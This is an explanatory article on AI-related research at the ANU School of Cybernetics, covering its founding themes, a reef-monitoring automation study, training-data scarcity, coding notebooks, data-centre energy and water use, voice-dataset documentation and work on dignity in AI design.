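# Research on AI systems at the ANU School of Cybernetics

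## The school and the questions it asks of AI systems

The School of Cybernetics is a research and teaching unit of the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Its researchers study artificial intelligence together with the people who build and use it, the organisations that run it and the settings where it is used. Their backgrounds include computer science, systems engineering, medical anthropology, journalism and nuclear physics. Their projects include reef monitoring, water governance and a national survey of how Australians use AI.

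The school grew out of the 3A Institute (3Ai), named for autonomy, agency and assurance. Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who came to ANU from Intel, founded the institute in 2017 with Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Computerworld reported at the time that Bell used "assurance" to mean risk, indemnity, privacy and trust. ANU hoped for a new applied science and promised that the institute would establish "a suite of distinctive critical questions".

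In 2021 the institute became the School of Cybernetics. Bell directed it until 2023 and became vice-chancellor of the university in 2024. Katherine Daniell, who trained in engineering, arts and public policy, succeeded Bell as director, according to the school's *School of Cybernetics announces new Director* (2024). The school still named Daniell as its director in September 2026.

### Feedback and cyber-physical systems

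Cybernetics is the study of how machines, living things and organisations steer themselves by feedback. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as input and changes what the system does next. In a heated aquarium, for example, a sensor measures the water temperature, and a thermostat compares the reading with a setting and switches the heater on if the water is too cold. As the water warms, the readings rise and the thermostat switches the heater off. Nobody has to calculate in advance how much heat the tank will lose overnight, because the heater responds to each new reading. A cybernetician also counts the owner as part of the system, since the owner may raise the setting when the fish look sluggish and lower it again after seeing the power bill.

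In *Why we need a cybernetic future*, Bell writes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word "cybernetics" in 1946. Mathematicians, anthropologists, psychologists and others then worked on the idea at the Macy conferences in New York until 1953. Three years later, a summer workshop at Dartmouth launched "artificial intelligence" on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Bell argues that this new field began with fewer voices and fewer questions, and that it stopped treating technology, people and ecology as one changing system. This account comes from the school's founder and supports the founder's case. Engineers still use feedback in control theory, and Bell credits Wiener with some of that field's core ideas. Bell wants to bring back a wider feedback loop that includes the technology's owner.

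The school is wary of the term "AI" for a related reason. In *The new cybernetics*, its staff complain that the term has become a catch-all. There is usually a plainer word for what a given system does, such as robotics or data mining, and people use search engines and drones every day without calling them AI. By some definitions, nothing built so far would qualify as AI. The school therefore prefers "cyber-physical system", a system that senses its surroundings, infers something from the data and acts on the physical world. Many such systems now use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to data instead of writing every rule by hand, and some can adapt their behaviour as new data arrive.

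The preferred term is useful because it keeps attention on a particular machine in a particular place. It fits a chatbot poorly, since a chatbot takes in and returns text, and it has to be read much more broadly to cover the school's later research on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content in response to a prompt).

### The six founding themes

3Ai started with the three themes in its name and later added interfaces, indicators and intent. The ANU School of Cybernetics still works with all six, and describes them as the beginnings of "a critical practice of engineering". Each theme covers several questions, and the table paraphrases those that a designer could most easily act on.

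| Theme | What a designer has to ask |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | We can make this system run on its own, but should we? What might we lose in turning a human process into a machine's? |
| Agency | How much may the system decide without a person? If it learns, may it change its own behaviour? Who can override it? |
| Assurance | Which laws apply, and are they good enough? How can we show users, and everyone else, that it is safe? |
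| Interfaces | How will people know that they are dealing with an AI system? Does the type of interface change how they relate to it? |
| Indicators | What should count as success? Could our choice of measure change what the system is for? |
| Intent | Why does the system exist, and whom does it serve? What power do its commissioners and designers have over the people it affects? |

The school distinguishes "autonomous" from "automated" but treats the difference as an open question. In *Trust & Safety*, a chapter for a national robotics roadmap, Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) base the distinction on uncertainty. An automated system carries out a predefined task in conditions that hardly vary, while an autonomous one works at least partly on its own where much is uncertain. The aquarium heater is automated, whereas a vehicle that has to find its way around a reef in a shifting current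 might count as autonomous.

Indicators may be the least familiar of the six. A measure of success is part of a feedback loop, because managers reward whatever raises the number and designers adjust the system accordingly. After a few rounds, the system may be better at raising the number than at fulfilling its original purpose. A designer who leaves the choice of measure to the end of a project therefore overlooks something that shapes the design.

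### *Begin with the human*

*Begin with the human*, a 2020 chapter by Williams, Nabavi, Bell, Daniell and five colleagues, addresses trust and safety. It starts from control systems, such as thermostats and aircraft autopilots, which regulate the behaviour of other systems. An engineer who writes a fixed rule into a controller can work out beforehand how it will respond to a given reading. If the controller learns, the same reading may produce a different response next month. Williams and colleagues see opportunities in this as well as problems for the people who create, manage and govern such systems. They single out the conceptual difficulty of defining a model for thinking about systems that may learn, evolve and act without human intervention.

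Devitt and colleagues note that users can now update a robot's software easily, and that each update can change how the robot performs. A certificate issued before the sale may therefore no longer describe the robot accurately. Frequent updates also leave too little time for traditional certification, so they expect that developers will have to automate some of the checking and continue it while the robot is in use.

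Williams and colleagues propose an analytical framework for trust and safety and demonstrate it on a historical example. They treat both as key factors in "shared context", roughly a common grasp of the situation among people and machines that work as a team. A pilot and an autopilot lose shared context, for example, if the autopilot changes mode and the pilot doesn't notice, even though neither has broken down. The chapter appeared in *Human-Machine Shared Contexts* (Lawless, Mittu and Sofge, 2020), a book on this theme whose contributors debate, for instance, how a machine could explain its decisions to people who rely on intuition.

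The outcome of a historical example is known, so researchers can test whether a framework draws attention to what turned out to matter. Hindsight makes this test easy, and it cannot show that designers using the framework would have chosen differently at the time. A live project is a harder test, and 3Ai already had one on the Great Barrier Reef.

### The Great Barrier Reef project

The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park covers an area the size of Italy. The Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS), a research agency in Townsville, monitors the reef's health, and in late 2018 3Ai offered to study how AIMS planned to automate more of this work. When the project began, AIMS staff still collected and processed most of the data by hand. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Cyber Physical Systems in Practice* (2020) reports that AIMS considered manual collection slow, expensive and hard to extend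 safely. AIMS wanted many more autonomous vehicles, above and below the water, without more human involvement. The vehicles would carry various sensors and upload their data automatically for processing, analysis and distribution.

AIMS set a target of doubling the yearly output of information, at half the unit cost and in half the time. The plan was to learn more about the reef for the same money, since halving the unit cost would offset doubling the output.

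3Ai studied the organisation as much as the machines. Its researchers wanted to know what had pushed AIMS towards automation and how the change was affecting people's practices and expectations. Devitt and colleagues report that the researchers interviewed AIMS scientists and technicians, gathered origin stories and analysed how people across the organisation talked about the new systems. The researchers also used critical systems heuristics, a set of questions that the Swiss scholar Werner Ulrich devised in the 1980s to find out who benefits from a system, who controls it, whose knowledge counts in it and who is affected by it without having had a say.

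3Ai compared people's trust in data from automated systems with their trust in data from human divers, and found that they trusted the divers' data more. One explanation was that divers can use common sense and their experience on the reef to notice mistakes. But 3Ai also observed that people had more confidence in the data simply because the divers were human.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If staff trust divers because divers catch mistakes, engineers can add another check, such as having a reef scientist review odd readings. A better sensor will not help much if staff trust divers because they are people. The published case study gives too little detail to show how much weight each explanation deserves. Devitt and colleagues do not say how many interviews they held or how large the gap in trust was, and they do not compare the accuracy of the two kinds of data. They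 also report no finding about physical safety, although the project set out to explore safety as well as trust.

An ordinary engineering review would have covered more of this ground than the school's complaints about narrow thinking might suggest. Devitt and colleagues describe good practice in which reviewers identify and manage hazards across the whole system. They look at operators' workload, screen design, maintenance and how the system changes over the years, as well as collision avoidance and fault detection. The school's approach should be compared with a review of that kind. 3Ai doesn't sort its material under the six themes in either of its accounts of the reef project, but the material fits them fairly easily.

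Asking about autonomy is useful because it can reveal tasks that a reviewer might miss. A reviewer would check that an underwater vehicle holds its course and returns before its battery runs down. A designer who asks what AIMS might lose by replacing a diver would also consider the diver's habit of noticing when a reading makes no sense. A camera's specification won't include that task unless somebody thinks to add it.

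The theme of indicators applies even more strongly, because all three parts of AIMS's target measure productivity and none measures whether the data are right or whether reef scientists believe them. The ANU School of Cybernetics warns against using productivity and efficiency alone as measures of success. The interviews provide a reason for that warning here, because AIMS gains little from doubling its data if its own staff discount the new half. There is a similar gap in assurance. A safety reviewer would have no cause to object to a vehicle that passed every safety test and harmed nobody, even if scientists hesitated to use the surveys it sent back.

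The question of agency adds less, since any competent reviewer would ask who can stop the vehicle. It becomes more interesting when applied to the software that interprets the images. If that software learns from new data, it might score the same patch of coral differently from one year to the next, and a scientist comparing the two years could mistake a change in the program for a change in the reef. The question of interfaces also applies to reports, because the people who rely on reef data may never see a vehicle. Someone has to decide whether those reports will mark which figures came from machines.

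The remaining question is about intent. Reviewers normally take a system's purpose from the client and ask whether the design meets it. 3Ai could ask about the purpose itself. The school described the project as an opportunity to redefine people's traditional roles in marine data collection, and a target for unit cost doesn't account for the interests of the technicians and divers who hold those roles.

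In June 2020 the ANU School of Cybernetics described the research as early-stage. Devitt and colleagues called it ongoing in April 2021, and in June 2026 the school's project page still listed it as under way, with no final results. Meanwhile, AIMS built *ReefScan*, a suite of automated monitoring systems that combines machine learning, imaging sensors and robotics. In *Use of autonomous vessels for coral reef monitoring*, Harvey, Davis and colleagues (2025) told a marine science conference that the agency's engineers had also developed a three-metre catamaran that does the equivalent of two standard kinds of reef survey with full autonomy. AIMS credits ReefScan to its partners and to more than 35 years of monitoring experience, and does not mention 3Ai. It is unclear whether the interviews changed anything about the machines.

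### Questions without a pass mark

If someone had raised the finding about trust at a design meeting at AIMS, the engineers might have tried to persuade staff to accept automated data, or they might have kept divers on some reefs as a check and accepted the higher cost. Considering the six themes would have made them aware of this choice, which they would have missed by looking only at the productivity target. But the themes don't determine which option is better or how much trust is enough.

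Engineering standards are better tests than the question "whom does it serve?" because a designer can fail to meet them. In the standards for machine control systems that Devitt and colleagues review, the required design depends on the level of risk, and at the higher levels the designer must include redundant controls that detect faults. Australian workplace law requires employers to control risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase is vague, but a court can still find that an employer fell short of it.

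*Theory to Practice* (2024), an ANU Defence Institute policy brief on autonomous systems, treats trust the way engineers treat safety, as a standard of operation rather than a capability of the machine. The law already requires safety assurance for safety-critical systems, but trust has no equivalent threshold so far. The brief's central question, seven years after Bell put trust on 3Ai's agenda, is which measures, procedures and boundaries would demonstrate trustworthiness.

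The themes also don't specify who decides when answers conflict. Managers may want volume while scientists want a diver's judgement, and a designer who asks about power will learn of this conflict but not whose view should prevail. Devitt and colleagues include an answer in the same chapter, from another ANU project called Humanising Machine Intelligence. Its researchers hold that moral disagreement about AI is no different from moral disagreement elsewhere, and that democracy is the only workable way found so far to accommodate it without mass oppression. They conclude that democratic institutions should choose the values that go into AI systems, within limits such as human rights and Indigenous land claims. However, a parliament seems unlikely to choose between gliders and divers for a particular reef.

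The school has a partial reply. Its staff say that questions about autonomy play out differently in each use and context, which is a reason not to set a single pass mark for every system, and they describe asking the right questions as the start of the work. Bell wants practitioners to use what they learn within "a practical decision-making framework" that covers a system from design to decommissioning. Bell and colleagues argued in *Do more data equal more truth?* (2021) that data give only a partial snapshot of people and places, so anyone who wants to use data to change something must first understand which questions to ask and which assumptions to suspend. The reef project partly supports this argument, since AIMS based its target on the assumption that more data would be better, and the interviews gave a reason to doubt it.

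Even though contexts differ, each project can still set its own threshold. AIMS could have agreed, for instance, that automated surveys would replace divers only where the two matched within a stated margin on a stated number of reefs, and it could have named the person who would rule on disputes. A team that worked through the six themes might well arrive at such a rule, but it could also finish without one. Bell conceded something close to this at the school's launch. According to InnovationAus' *Cybernetics and the future of policy*, Bell admitted that cybernetics practitioners need to do better at studying metrics, and suggested throughput, the time something takes to get from one point in a system to another, as an obvious place to begin. However, throughput is a measure of speed, which AIMS already had.

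## The data, software, energy and water that AI depends on

AIMS could plan to double its reef data because a vehicle can make more trips. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cannot double their data in the same way, because they train the models largely on text that people have already written. Kathy Reid, a PhD researcher at the school who studies the data behind speech technologies, gave a talk about this shortage to several technical audiences in 2025. *The Token Wars* (Reid, 2025) describes a fight between AI companies and the people whose work they collect. Reid concludes that some things should not be open, an unusual position for a former president of Linux Australia, which promotes open-source software.

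### Running out of text

Before a model can process a dataset, software cuts it into chunks called tokens. In text, a token is often a word or part of one. A program might cut "unsustainable" into "un", "sustain" and "able" and replace each piece with a number. Developers can cut up images and video in a similar way. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software adjusts the model slightly when the prediction is inaccurate. Most chatbots use a design called the transformer, which has an attention mechanism that weights earlier tokens by how much they matter for the prediction. According to Reid, whoever obtains the most tokens can generally train the best models, "for various values of 'best'".

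Reid's evidence about demand for data includes a chart, *LLM Models* (2025), which plots the size of language models and their training sets by date. Other researchers have estimated the supply. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repetition, and projects that developers will have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. *The AI revolution is running out of data* (Jones, 2025) reports that usable web content grows by less than 10% a year while training sets more than double in size. At those rates, the biggest training set would outgrow a stock ten times its size in less than four years.

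Reid goes further than these forecasts. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Token Wars* (2025), she holds that the world has already passed "Peak Token", the point at which human-written text was most available. If usable web content is still growing, the total amount of human writing is unlikely to have peaked, so her claim makes more sense if it concerns text that developers can access and recognise as human. Jones reports that more websites now block the programs that copy their pages for AI companies, or forbid copying in their terms of use. Low-quality machine-written text, or "AI slop", is also filling the open web, and Reid calls this age the "slopocene". Both trends could reduce the supply of such human text. A chart of training sets can't show when that happened because it tracks how much text developers used, not how much was left, so the peak remains a conjecture.

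Reid also treats tokens as a commons, drawing on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Reid argues that tokens are rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. This is much less obvious for a blog post than for fish, because a hundred companies can copy the post without removing it. Reid supports the argument by pointing to model collapse, in which models get worse as developers train them on the output of earlier models. Model collapse can spoil a commons, but it resembles dumping waste in a fishery more than overfishing it. A polluted web might therefore need labels that identify machine-generated text to people and crawlers, rather than an equivalent of the catch limits that make sense for overfishing.

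The Interconnects newsletter article *We aren't running out of training data* argues that only open training data are running short, and cites record spending by large technology companies as a sign that their leaders still expect bigger models to pay off. If so, companies with enough money can buy licences for text that others can't use. This would weaken the forecast of a general shortage but leave Reid's conflict in place. Somebody who has spent ten years answering questions on a forum probably can't negotiate a price for that work, as a newspaper publisher can for its archive. Small developers and university researchers would also lose out, because they depend most on text that is free to use.

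Reid advises people who produce text, recordings or images to think of their work as capital and decide what to guard. She wants strong protection for rare data that matter for cultural, social or historical reasons, and she asks who gets to hoard the rest. Recordings of a language with few speakers might be an example of such rare data. Deciding what to guard is difficult, though, because speakers who keep their recordings out of training sets may also end up with software that doesn't understand them. Reid uses the term "alateral damage" for distant and unintended consequences of a technology that seems harmless, and some of the defences against AI companies could cause such damage too.

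### What coding notebooks hide

Developers also depend on software that other people wrote. In *Machine Learning practices and infrastructures*, Berman (2023) studied one kind, the coding notebook. The study came out of Glen Berman's PhD and isn't the School of Cybernetics' own research. The PhD was in ANU's School of Engineering, according to the HASS Digital Research Hub's *Glen Berman* page. Berman had earlier completed a master's degree in applied cybernetics at ANU, according to MINT Research's profile *Glen Berman*, and the School of Cybernetics lists Berman as an alumnus. Reid was among those who gave feedback on the paper.

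A notebook is a document divided into cells, some for code and others for notes. The user runs a piece of code, reads the result below it, changes the code and runs it again. Jupyter Notebook is an open-source notebook that began as a tool for scientific computing. Google Colab extends Jupyter and connects it to Google's cloud computers and file storage.

Berman studied how people use notebooks in machine learning. Previous researchers had mostly interviewed or surveyed developers about ethics. Berman instead used Stack Exchange, a network of forums where programmers ask for help, on the theory that people notice a tool when it fails them. In November 2022 Berman collected questions from five forums: Stack Overflow, Cross Validated, Data Science, Computer Science and Software Engineering. Filtering left 36,940 questions about machine learning that mentioned notebooks and 9,634 about notebooks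 that mentioned machine learning. After merging the two sets and removing duplicates, Berman had 21,555. Since this is smaller than the first set alone, that set must have contained many repeats, perhaps because questions with several tags appeared more than once.

Berman sorted the questions with a topic model, a statistical program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts. The program doesn't use the words' meanings. If "gpu", "cpu" and "cuda" often occur together, it groups them into one topic, and a person then has to work out that the topic is computing hardware. It also treats each question as a mixture of topics. The labels are evidently rough. When one user asked how to load a data file in Jupyter, the model assigned 44% of the question to the topic that Berman associates with Google Colab and only 31% to the Jupyter topic.

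Berman had to choose the number of topics, and tried values from 10 to 60, looking for topics whose words belonged together and didn't overlap too much with other topics. About 25 gave the best balance, but Berman chose 30 after inspecting the results. An algorithm then grouped the topics into three clusters according to how often they occurred together. Berman named the clusters infrastructure and inter-dependencies, data manipulation, and model training. Berman then closely read some of the questions that best represented them, favouring those with many views.

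The infrastructure cluster made up a much larger share of the questions than model training did. In one popular question, a user wanted to train a model on their own computer's graphics chip, which required five layers of hardware and software, including the notebook, to work together. Berman therefore describes notebooks as "coordination hubs". They are also "learning laboratories", in which people try out one another's code and data. The same datasets come up often, with 834 questions mentioning MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 436 mentioning the picture collection ImageNet.

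Berman concludes that notebooks are becoming infrastructure for machine learning. Berman draws on the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who argued that people stop noticing infrastructure once they have learned to use it, and notice it again when it breaks down. Similarly, a notebook user can import a finished model with a few lines of code and never see the choices behind it. In one of Berman's examples, a tutorial on detecting objects in pictures uses a model trained on a dataset that labels 91 kinds of object, including forks, knives and spoons but not chopsticks. A developer who reuses the code inherits that gap, and running the notebook won't reveal it. In another example, a function that turns words into numbers converts them to lower case by default, so a model can't distinguish the company Apple from the fruit.

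These examples show problems with the imported software more than with notebooks. The dataset would still lack chopsticks if the developer used the same model in an ordinary program. Berman argues that notebooks add to the problem by encouraging speed, since the user types something, gets an answer at once and moves on. That is plausible, but notebooks also have cells for written notes, where an author could easily state where the training data came from. Berman also suggests that designers could use the notebook format for tools that prompt developers to reflect.

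Forum questions can't show how often developers overlook the origin of their data. As Berman acknowledges, people ask for help when they are stuck, so they rarely post about habits that cause no trouble. A developer who never wonders about a dataset's origin won't post a question about it, and neither will one who has looked it up. The people who post may also differ from developers in general. All five forums were in English, and Berman cites a finding that women made up 5.8% of contributors to the largest, Stack Overflow, in 2016. Berman also didn't compare the program's topics with a human sorting of the same questions. The data end a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many programmers now take such questions to a chatbot.

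### Energy and water

The school's main research on water is about the machines used to manage it. Its director, Katherine Daniell, led *Cyber-physical systems in water management and governance* (2023), a literature review, with colleagues from ANU's Fenner School of Environment and Society and its Institute for Water Futures. Such systems now operate in many parts of a river basin. The school's *New water governance research sheds light on the need for cybernetic approaches* (2023) mentions smart meters that find leaks, sensors that help predict algal blooms, and monitoring systems for dams. On farms, software combines readings from drones, satellites and ground sensors with information about crops, soil and weather to schedule irrigation.

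Daniell and colleagues argue that designers of these systems should also consider the people who use them, local politics and the surrounding ecosystem. Daniell adds that a system may benefit one farm without benefiting the whole basin. If smart irrigation saves a farmer a tenth of the water and the farmer uses it to plant another field, no more water stays in the river, even though the system works as promised. The sensors and computers also need minerals, energy and water. Daniell wants people to ask whether the benefits justify using these resources, and which systems they want.

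Answering the first of those questions would require measuring both sides. The ANU School of Cybernetics doesn't appear to have measured AI's energy use, and no title on its list of projects suggests that it plans to. Its contribution on this subject is analysis and commentary. The school's *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) lists data centre water use among the topics that the school's experts discussed in the media that year, but doesn't identify the speaker or describe the argument.

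Australia's data centres used about four terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 2% of the grid's supply. This figure is from Yussuf's ABC News report *Demand for water cannot be an 'afterthought' in AI push* (2025), which misprints the unit as "terawatts". It covers all data centres, including those that store files or run business software, so AI's share is smaller. Yussuf reports that demand was expected to triple by 2030. The Climate Council's *Seizing the opportunity to do data centres right* says that the national market operator, AEMO, has since forecast faster growth than modelling from 2025 assumed.

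Figures for water need more care. Yussuf cites an estimate that a one-megawatt data centre can use up to 25.5 million litres a year for cooling, "comparable to the daily water use of about 300,000 people". This compares a year of cooling with one day of people's use. Over a year, the same water would supply only about 820 people. Still, Sydney Water has projected that data centres could use about a quarter of the city's drinking water by the end of the decade. Hosseini (2026), in *What AI data centres really mean for Australia's water supply*, rejects the viral claims about water use and argues that the real issues are where companies build, which water they use and how they report it. EconoTimes' *Unsustainable* (2026) noted in September that Australia lacks the data to work out how much energy and water its planned data centres will need.

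Better reporting would have to cover energy and water together. Cooling systems that evaporate water use less electricity than closed systems that recirculate it. If a government judged data centres by water alone, operators could improve their scores by using more electricity. The school's indicators theme is meant to catch this sort of problem. A single total for litres would also hide the difference between a centre that runs on recycled wastewater and one that uses the same amount of drinking water, which puts more strain on a city.

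### A map of the supply chain

Running a data centre takes electricity and cooling water, but other resources are needed long before it is switched on. *Calculating Empires* (Crawford and Joler, 2023) places these earlier needs in a history of technology and power since 1500. Kate Crawford, who studies the social and political effects of AI, spent her 2022–2023 residency at the school finishing the work with Vladan Joler. The school hosted part of the work, but the project belongs to Knowing Machines, an international research group. The credits list the Sloan Foundation, the Robert Bosch Academy and Fondazione Prada as supporters, and include thanks to the school.

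The work is a very large diagram with hundreds of drawings and short texts. Time runs upwards from the sixteenth century, and the different systems are arranged side by side. A reader who starts on the left can follow data from communication devices and cables into archives and training sets, then into models that programmers and low-paid online workers helped to shape, and on to the data centres that run them. Colonialism, industrial production, energy and the minerals in the earth's crust appear further right. Crawford and Joler argue that today's technology industry continues to take land, labour and resources as earlier empires did. In the exhibition leaflet, *The Overwhelming Now*, they write that text boxes, touchscreens and secret supply chains hide how AI works and what it consumes.

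The diagram shows clearly that a chatbot depends on mines and power stations as well as on code. It is weaker evidence for the historical argument, because its makers chose what to include and where to put it, and they themselves call the result "partial" and "subjective". Putting a colonial trade route and a data centre on the same sheet suggests a connection, but historians would need other evidence to show that one led to the other. The diagram also doesn't provide the kind of figure a water authority needs when a company applies to build a data centre.

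An earlier map by the same pair, *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), has a narrower focus on the labour, data and natural resources behind a single Amazon Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Calculating Empires*, the school displayed this map for 18 months and made a portable version for teaching. Designers may find it more useful than the later map, which starts in 1500, because they can more easily list the parts of their own product and ask where each one came from.

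## Building AI responsibly: voice data, dignity and tests of the tools

An Amazon Echo also depends on recordings of people talking, because its speech-to-text software is trained on them. In *Right the Docs* (2023), Kathy Reid and Elizabeth Williams looked at how developers describe such recordings to one another. Reid did this work before her talk on the token shortage, and Williams was the lead author of *Begin with the human*.

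### Accents and voice data

Developers train a speech recogniser on recordings paired with written transcripts. If nearly all the speakers are North American, the model mostly learns North American vowels. A New Zealander's "pen" sounds much like an American's "pin", so the recogniser may well write "pin". A test can miss the problem if the test recordings come from the same collection. If 95% of the speech is in accents where the recogniser gets 5% of words wrong, and the rest is in accents where it gets 30% wrong, the average error is still only about 6%.

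Dataset documentation records what a dataset contains, where it came from and what it is for. If it broke down the speakers by accent, a developer could see which accents were underrepresented before training and record more people, or at least measure the error for each accent. Reid and Williams wanted to know how often the documentation of voice data makes this possible.

The research team approached 32 people who worked with voice data or something close to it, and 13 agreed to an interview. These ten men and three women lived in seven countries, and most were researchers or engineers. The interviewers asked them to describe the whole life cycle of a voice dataset and followed up on anything related to bias. They stopped at 13 interviews because the answers had begun to repeat.

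Reid and Williams then searched the web for voice datasets and picked nine that differed in purpose and origin. They compared the datasets' documentation in seven categories: how to identify the dataset, its purpose, how it was made, its size and structure, its speakers and recording conditions, the models and papers that use it, and its risks to privacy and fairness. They had to cross-check painstakingly because the information was scattered across websites, academic papers and files inside the datasets. The table gives some of the results.

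| What the documentation covers | Datasets, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Total hours of speech | 9 |
| Speakers' gender | 8 |
| Language, in a standard code | 5 |
| Permanent identifier for the dataset | 3 |
| Speakers' accent | 2 |
| Speakers' age | 1 |
| Recording environment, stated explicitly | 1 |
| Dialect | 0 |
| Speakers' language background | 0 |

A developer could therefore check the balance of men and women in almost every dataset, but could check accents only in Common Voice, for which Mozilla collects recordings from volunteers, and the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, in which people say numbers. Only CHiME-5 had explicit information about the recording environment. Its makers recorded people at home for a competition in separating voices and needed that information for the task. Somebody training a recogniser for noisy kitchens would also want this information, which the other eight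 datasets did not give explicitly.

One interviewee had worked with a popular dataset for some time before listening to it and realising that all the voices were North American. The makers had stated this explicitly in their academic paper about the dataset, but an experienced user still missed it, which suggests that developers need the information in a predictable place. Listening to the recordings is a poor substitute for documentation that is easy to find. Another interviewee asked how one person could listen to 100,000 hours of speech, which would take 34 years at eight hours a day.

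Some interviewees created datasets for paying customers, who might specify the percentage of each accent. Reid and Williams call these interviewees "chefs" and their customers "diners". "Scavengers", many of them in open-source projects, use free datasets because they can't afford commercial ones, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. They therefore depend most on what strangers chose to write down. A fourth group, the "hoarders", store recordings in case they prove useful. The makers of one dataset had copied the structure of a well-known older one. Reid and Williams describe this as a reinforcing loop, since each copy makes the old format seem more normal.

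They propose a standard format for describing spoken-language datasets, recording software that asks new speakers for their details, and tools that measure the range of sounds and words in a dataset. They also want to study how well developers understand voice data. A standard format would have helped the interviewee who missed the sentence about North American voices, but it is harder to decide how the format should record accent. In a companion paper from 2023, Reid and Williams found that Common Voice contributors describe their own accents in diverse ways. Answers from a fixed list would be easier to count, but someone who grew up in Glasgow and has lived in Melbourne for 30 years might not find a suitable option. Detailed records can also expose people. Reid and Williams give the example of a Uyghur speaker in China, whose recordings might reveal membership of a marginalised group.

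The nine datasets were chosen for their variety, so they can show that a gap exists but not how common it is among voice datasets in general. The 19 people who declined to take part may also document their data differently from the 13 who agreed. All nine datasets were public, but Reid and Williams think companies' private documentation is unlikely to be much better, because research at Microsoft found that documentation practices there were largely ad hoc. The study didn't measure any recogniser's errors, so the evidence linking thin documentation to bad recognition comes from other people's research. Reid had a research partnership with the Mozilla Foundation, which did not fund the work.

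The supply of well-documented speech may have shrunk since then. O'Regan and Edlund (2026), in *Multi-Axis Speech Similarity via Factor-Partitioned Embeddings*, report that the English part of Common Voice has not been publicly available since mid-2025, after changes to its distribution terms, though some smaller languages had returned by the time they wrote. Without it, the only English dataset in Reid and Williams's sample with information on accents is the one in which people say numbers. O'Regan and Edlund, who work at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, used two other collections, one with 109 speakers and one with 120, both with various accents. But the collections classified accents differently and did not record every speaker's origin, problems Reid and Williams had complained of three years earlier. The two researchers therefore had to match English speakers by place of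 origin and leave out those whose origin was missing.

Reid's emphasis has moved from describing open data to asking which data should be open. *Right the Docs* already gave a reason to ask this. The volunteers whose voices make up LibriSpeech, a widely used dataset, had agreed to read audiobooks, but nobody had asked them about using the recordings to train speech recognisers.

### Ruster's work on dignity

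Lorenn Ruster's doctoral research concerns dignity. In 2021, as a master's student at the school, she asked whether public institutions should promote human flourishing as well as limit the harms of technology, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Looking at government AI Ethics instruments through a dignity lens* (2021). She worked on the question with Thea Snow of the Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that works with governments.

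Ruster and Snow define dignity as the inherent value and inherent vulnerability of individuals. On this view nobody can lose their dignity, but other people and technologies can respect or violate it. The Centre for Public Impact's *Exploring the role of dignity in government AI Ethics instruments* describes three ways an institution can act on dignity. The institution can prevent violations, for example by making an AI system comply with privacy law, remedy them by letting people contest the system's decisions, and promote dignity by involving the people affected in the design. Ruster calls the first two protective and the last proactive.

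This became the Dignity Lens, a method for examining decisions. Ruster and Snow tried it on the AI ethics documents of three governments. The Australian and Canadian documents didn't mention dignity, and the British one mentioned it once. These counts alone mean little, since a government can give people a right of appeal without using the word "dignity". A more informative result is that most of the measures Ruster and Snow found were protective.

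The next trial was on software. Our Community, an Australian social enterprise, had built CLASSIEfier to sort the more than 1.5 million grants on its SmartyGrants platform by sector, location and beneficiary. Paola Oliva-Altamirano, its director of data science, wanted to know whether her team had done everything it could to make the tool ethical. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *The ethics of automated classification* (2022) tells how she and Ruster went back over the tool's development:

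1. They collected the decisions that the team had made, such as how to protect confidential grant data and how accurate the model had to be.
2. They placed each decision at a stage of development. Ruster added these stages to the Lens during the project.
3. They matched it to the ten elements of dignity described by Donna Hicks, a specialist in conflict resolution. Recognition, acceptance of identity and the benefit of the doubt are three of them.
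4. They marked whether the decision protected dignity, promoted it or did both, and looked for elements and stages that the team had neglected.

If the software filed a grant to a refuge for Aboriginal women only under "housing", a button for correcting the label would be a remedy. Asking such organisations beforehand how they describe their work would promote recognition, but an engineer who was only checking for errors might not think to do it.

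Oliva-Altamirano was left asking whose dignity a decision affects, since the user, the owner of the data, the people described in it and the developer may want different things. She also thought the work would have gone faster if she had used the Lens from the start. SmartyGrants' *The ethics of automated classification* lists other benefits, including a shared language for debate and a record of decisions. But this trial took place after those decisions had been made, so it could only produce suggestions for later changes.

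Ruster's thesis, *Prototyping Proactive Responsible AI Practices*, reports on work with five entrepreneurial organisations and presents the Lens as one of three prototypes. She both observed and took part in the organisations' work. *Integrating ethics into early-stage tech development* (Ruster, 2024) reports more than 25 workshops between 2021 and 2023 with three start-ups and an organisation that supports such companies.

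Another prototype helps a company decide what to promise. One start-up of three or four people feared committing to principles that it couldn't put into practice. Over about 18 months, Ruster and the founders used thought experiments to work out which pledges they could keep on a start-up's budget. The last prototype is a set of habits for checking everyday work against such pledges. Ruster led some of these reflections, and some developers used a language model to prompt them to reflect while coding, as the ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight* (2026) describes.

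The Lens has stayed in use the longest. A seven-person data science team now uses it, with a wiki page for it and reminders in the team's task-tracking software. Using it led one data scientist to conclude that the team could involve stakeholders more meaningfully in the next version of a product. Schulz (2026), in *SmartyGrants a case study in keeping AI tools human*, reports that SmartyGrants reviews its AI tools at every stage and has given staff permission to delay a release. This permission matters because Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists a lack of power to act as one of the four common barriers to responsible work. But Schulz writes for the organisation's own news service and gives no example of staff delaying a release.

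In 2025 Rueda and colleagues argued that dignity is too ambiguous for AI ethics, that careless use has emptied it of meaning, and that discussing concrete values such as autonomy and equality instead may be more productive. Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, agree that the term is used carelessly but reject replacing it. They compare dignity with socioeconomic status, which depends on income, education and occupation but isn't the same as any one of them. Just as a researcher who measured only income would miss part of socioeconomic status, a designer who attended only to autonomy could neglect fairness.

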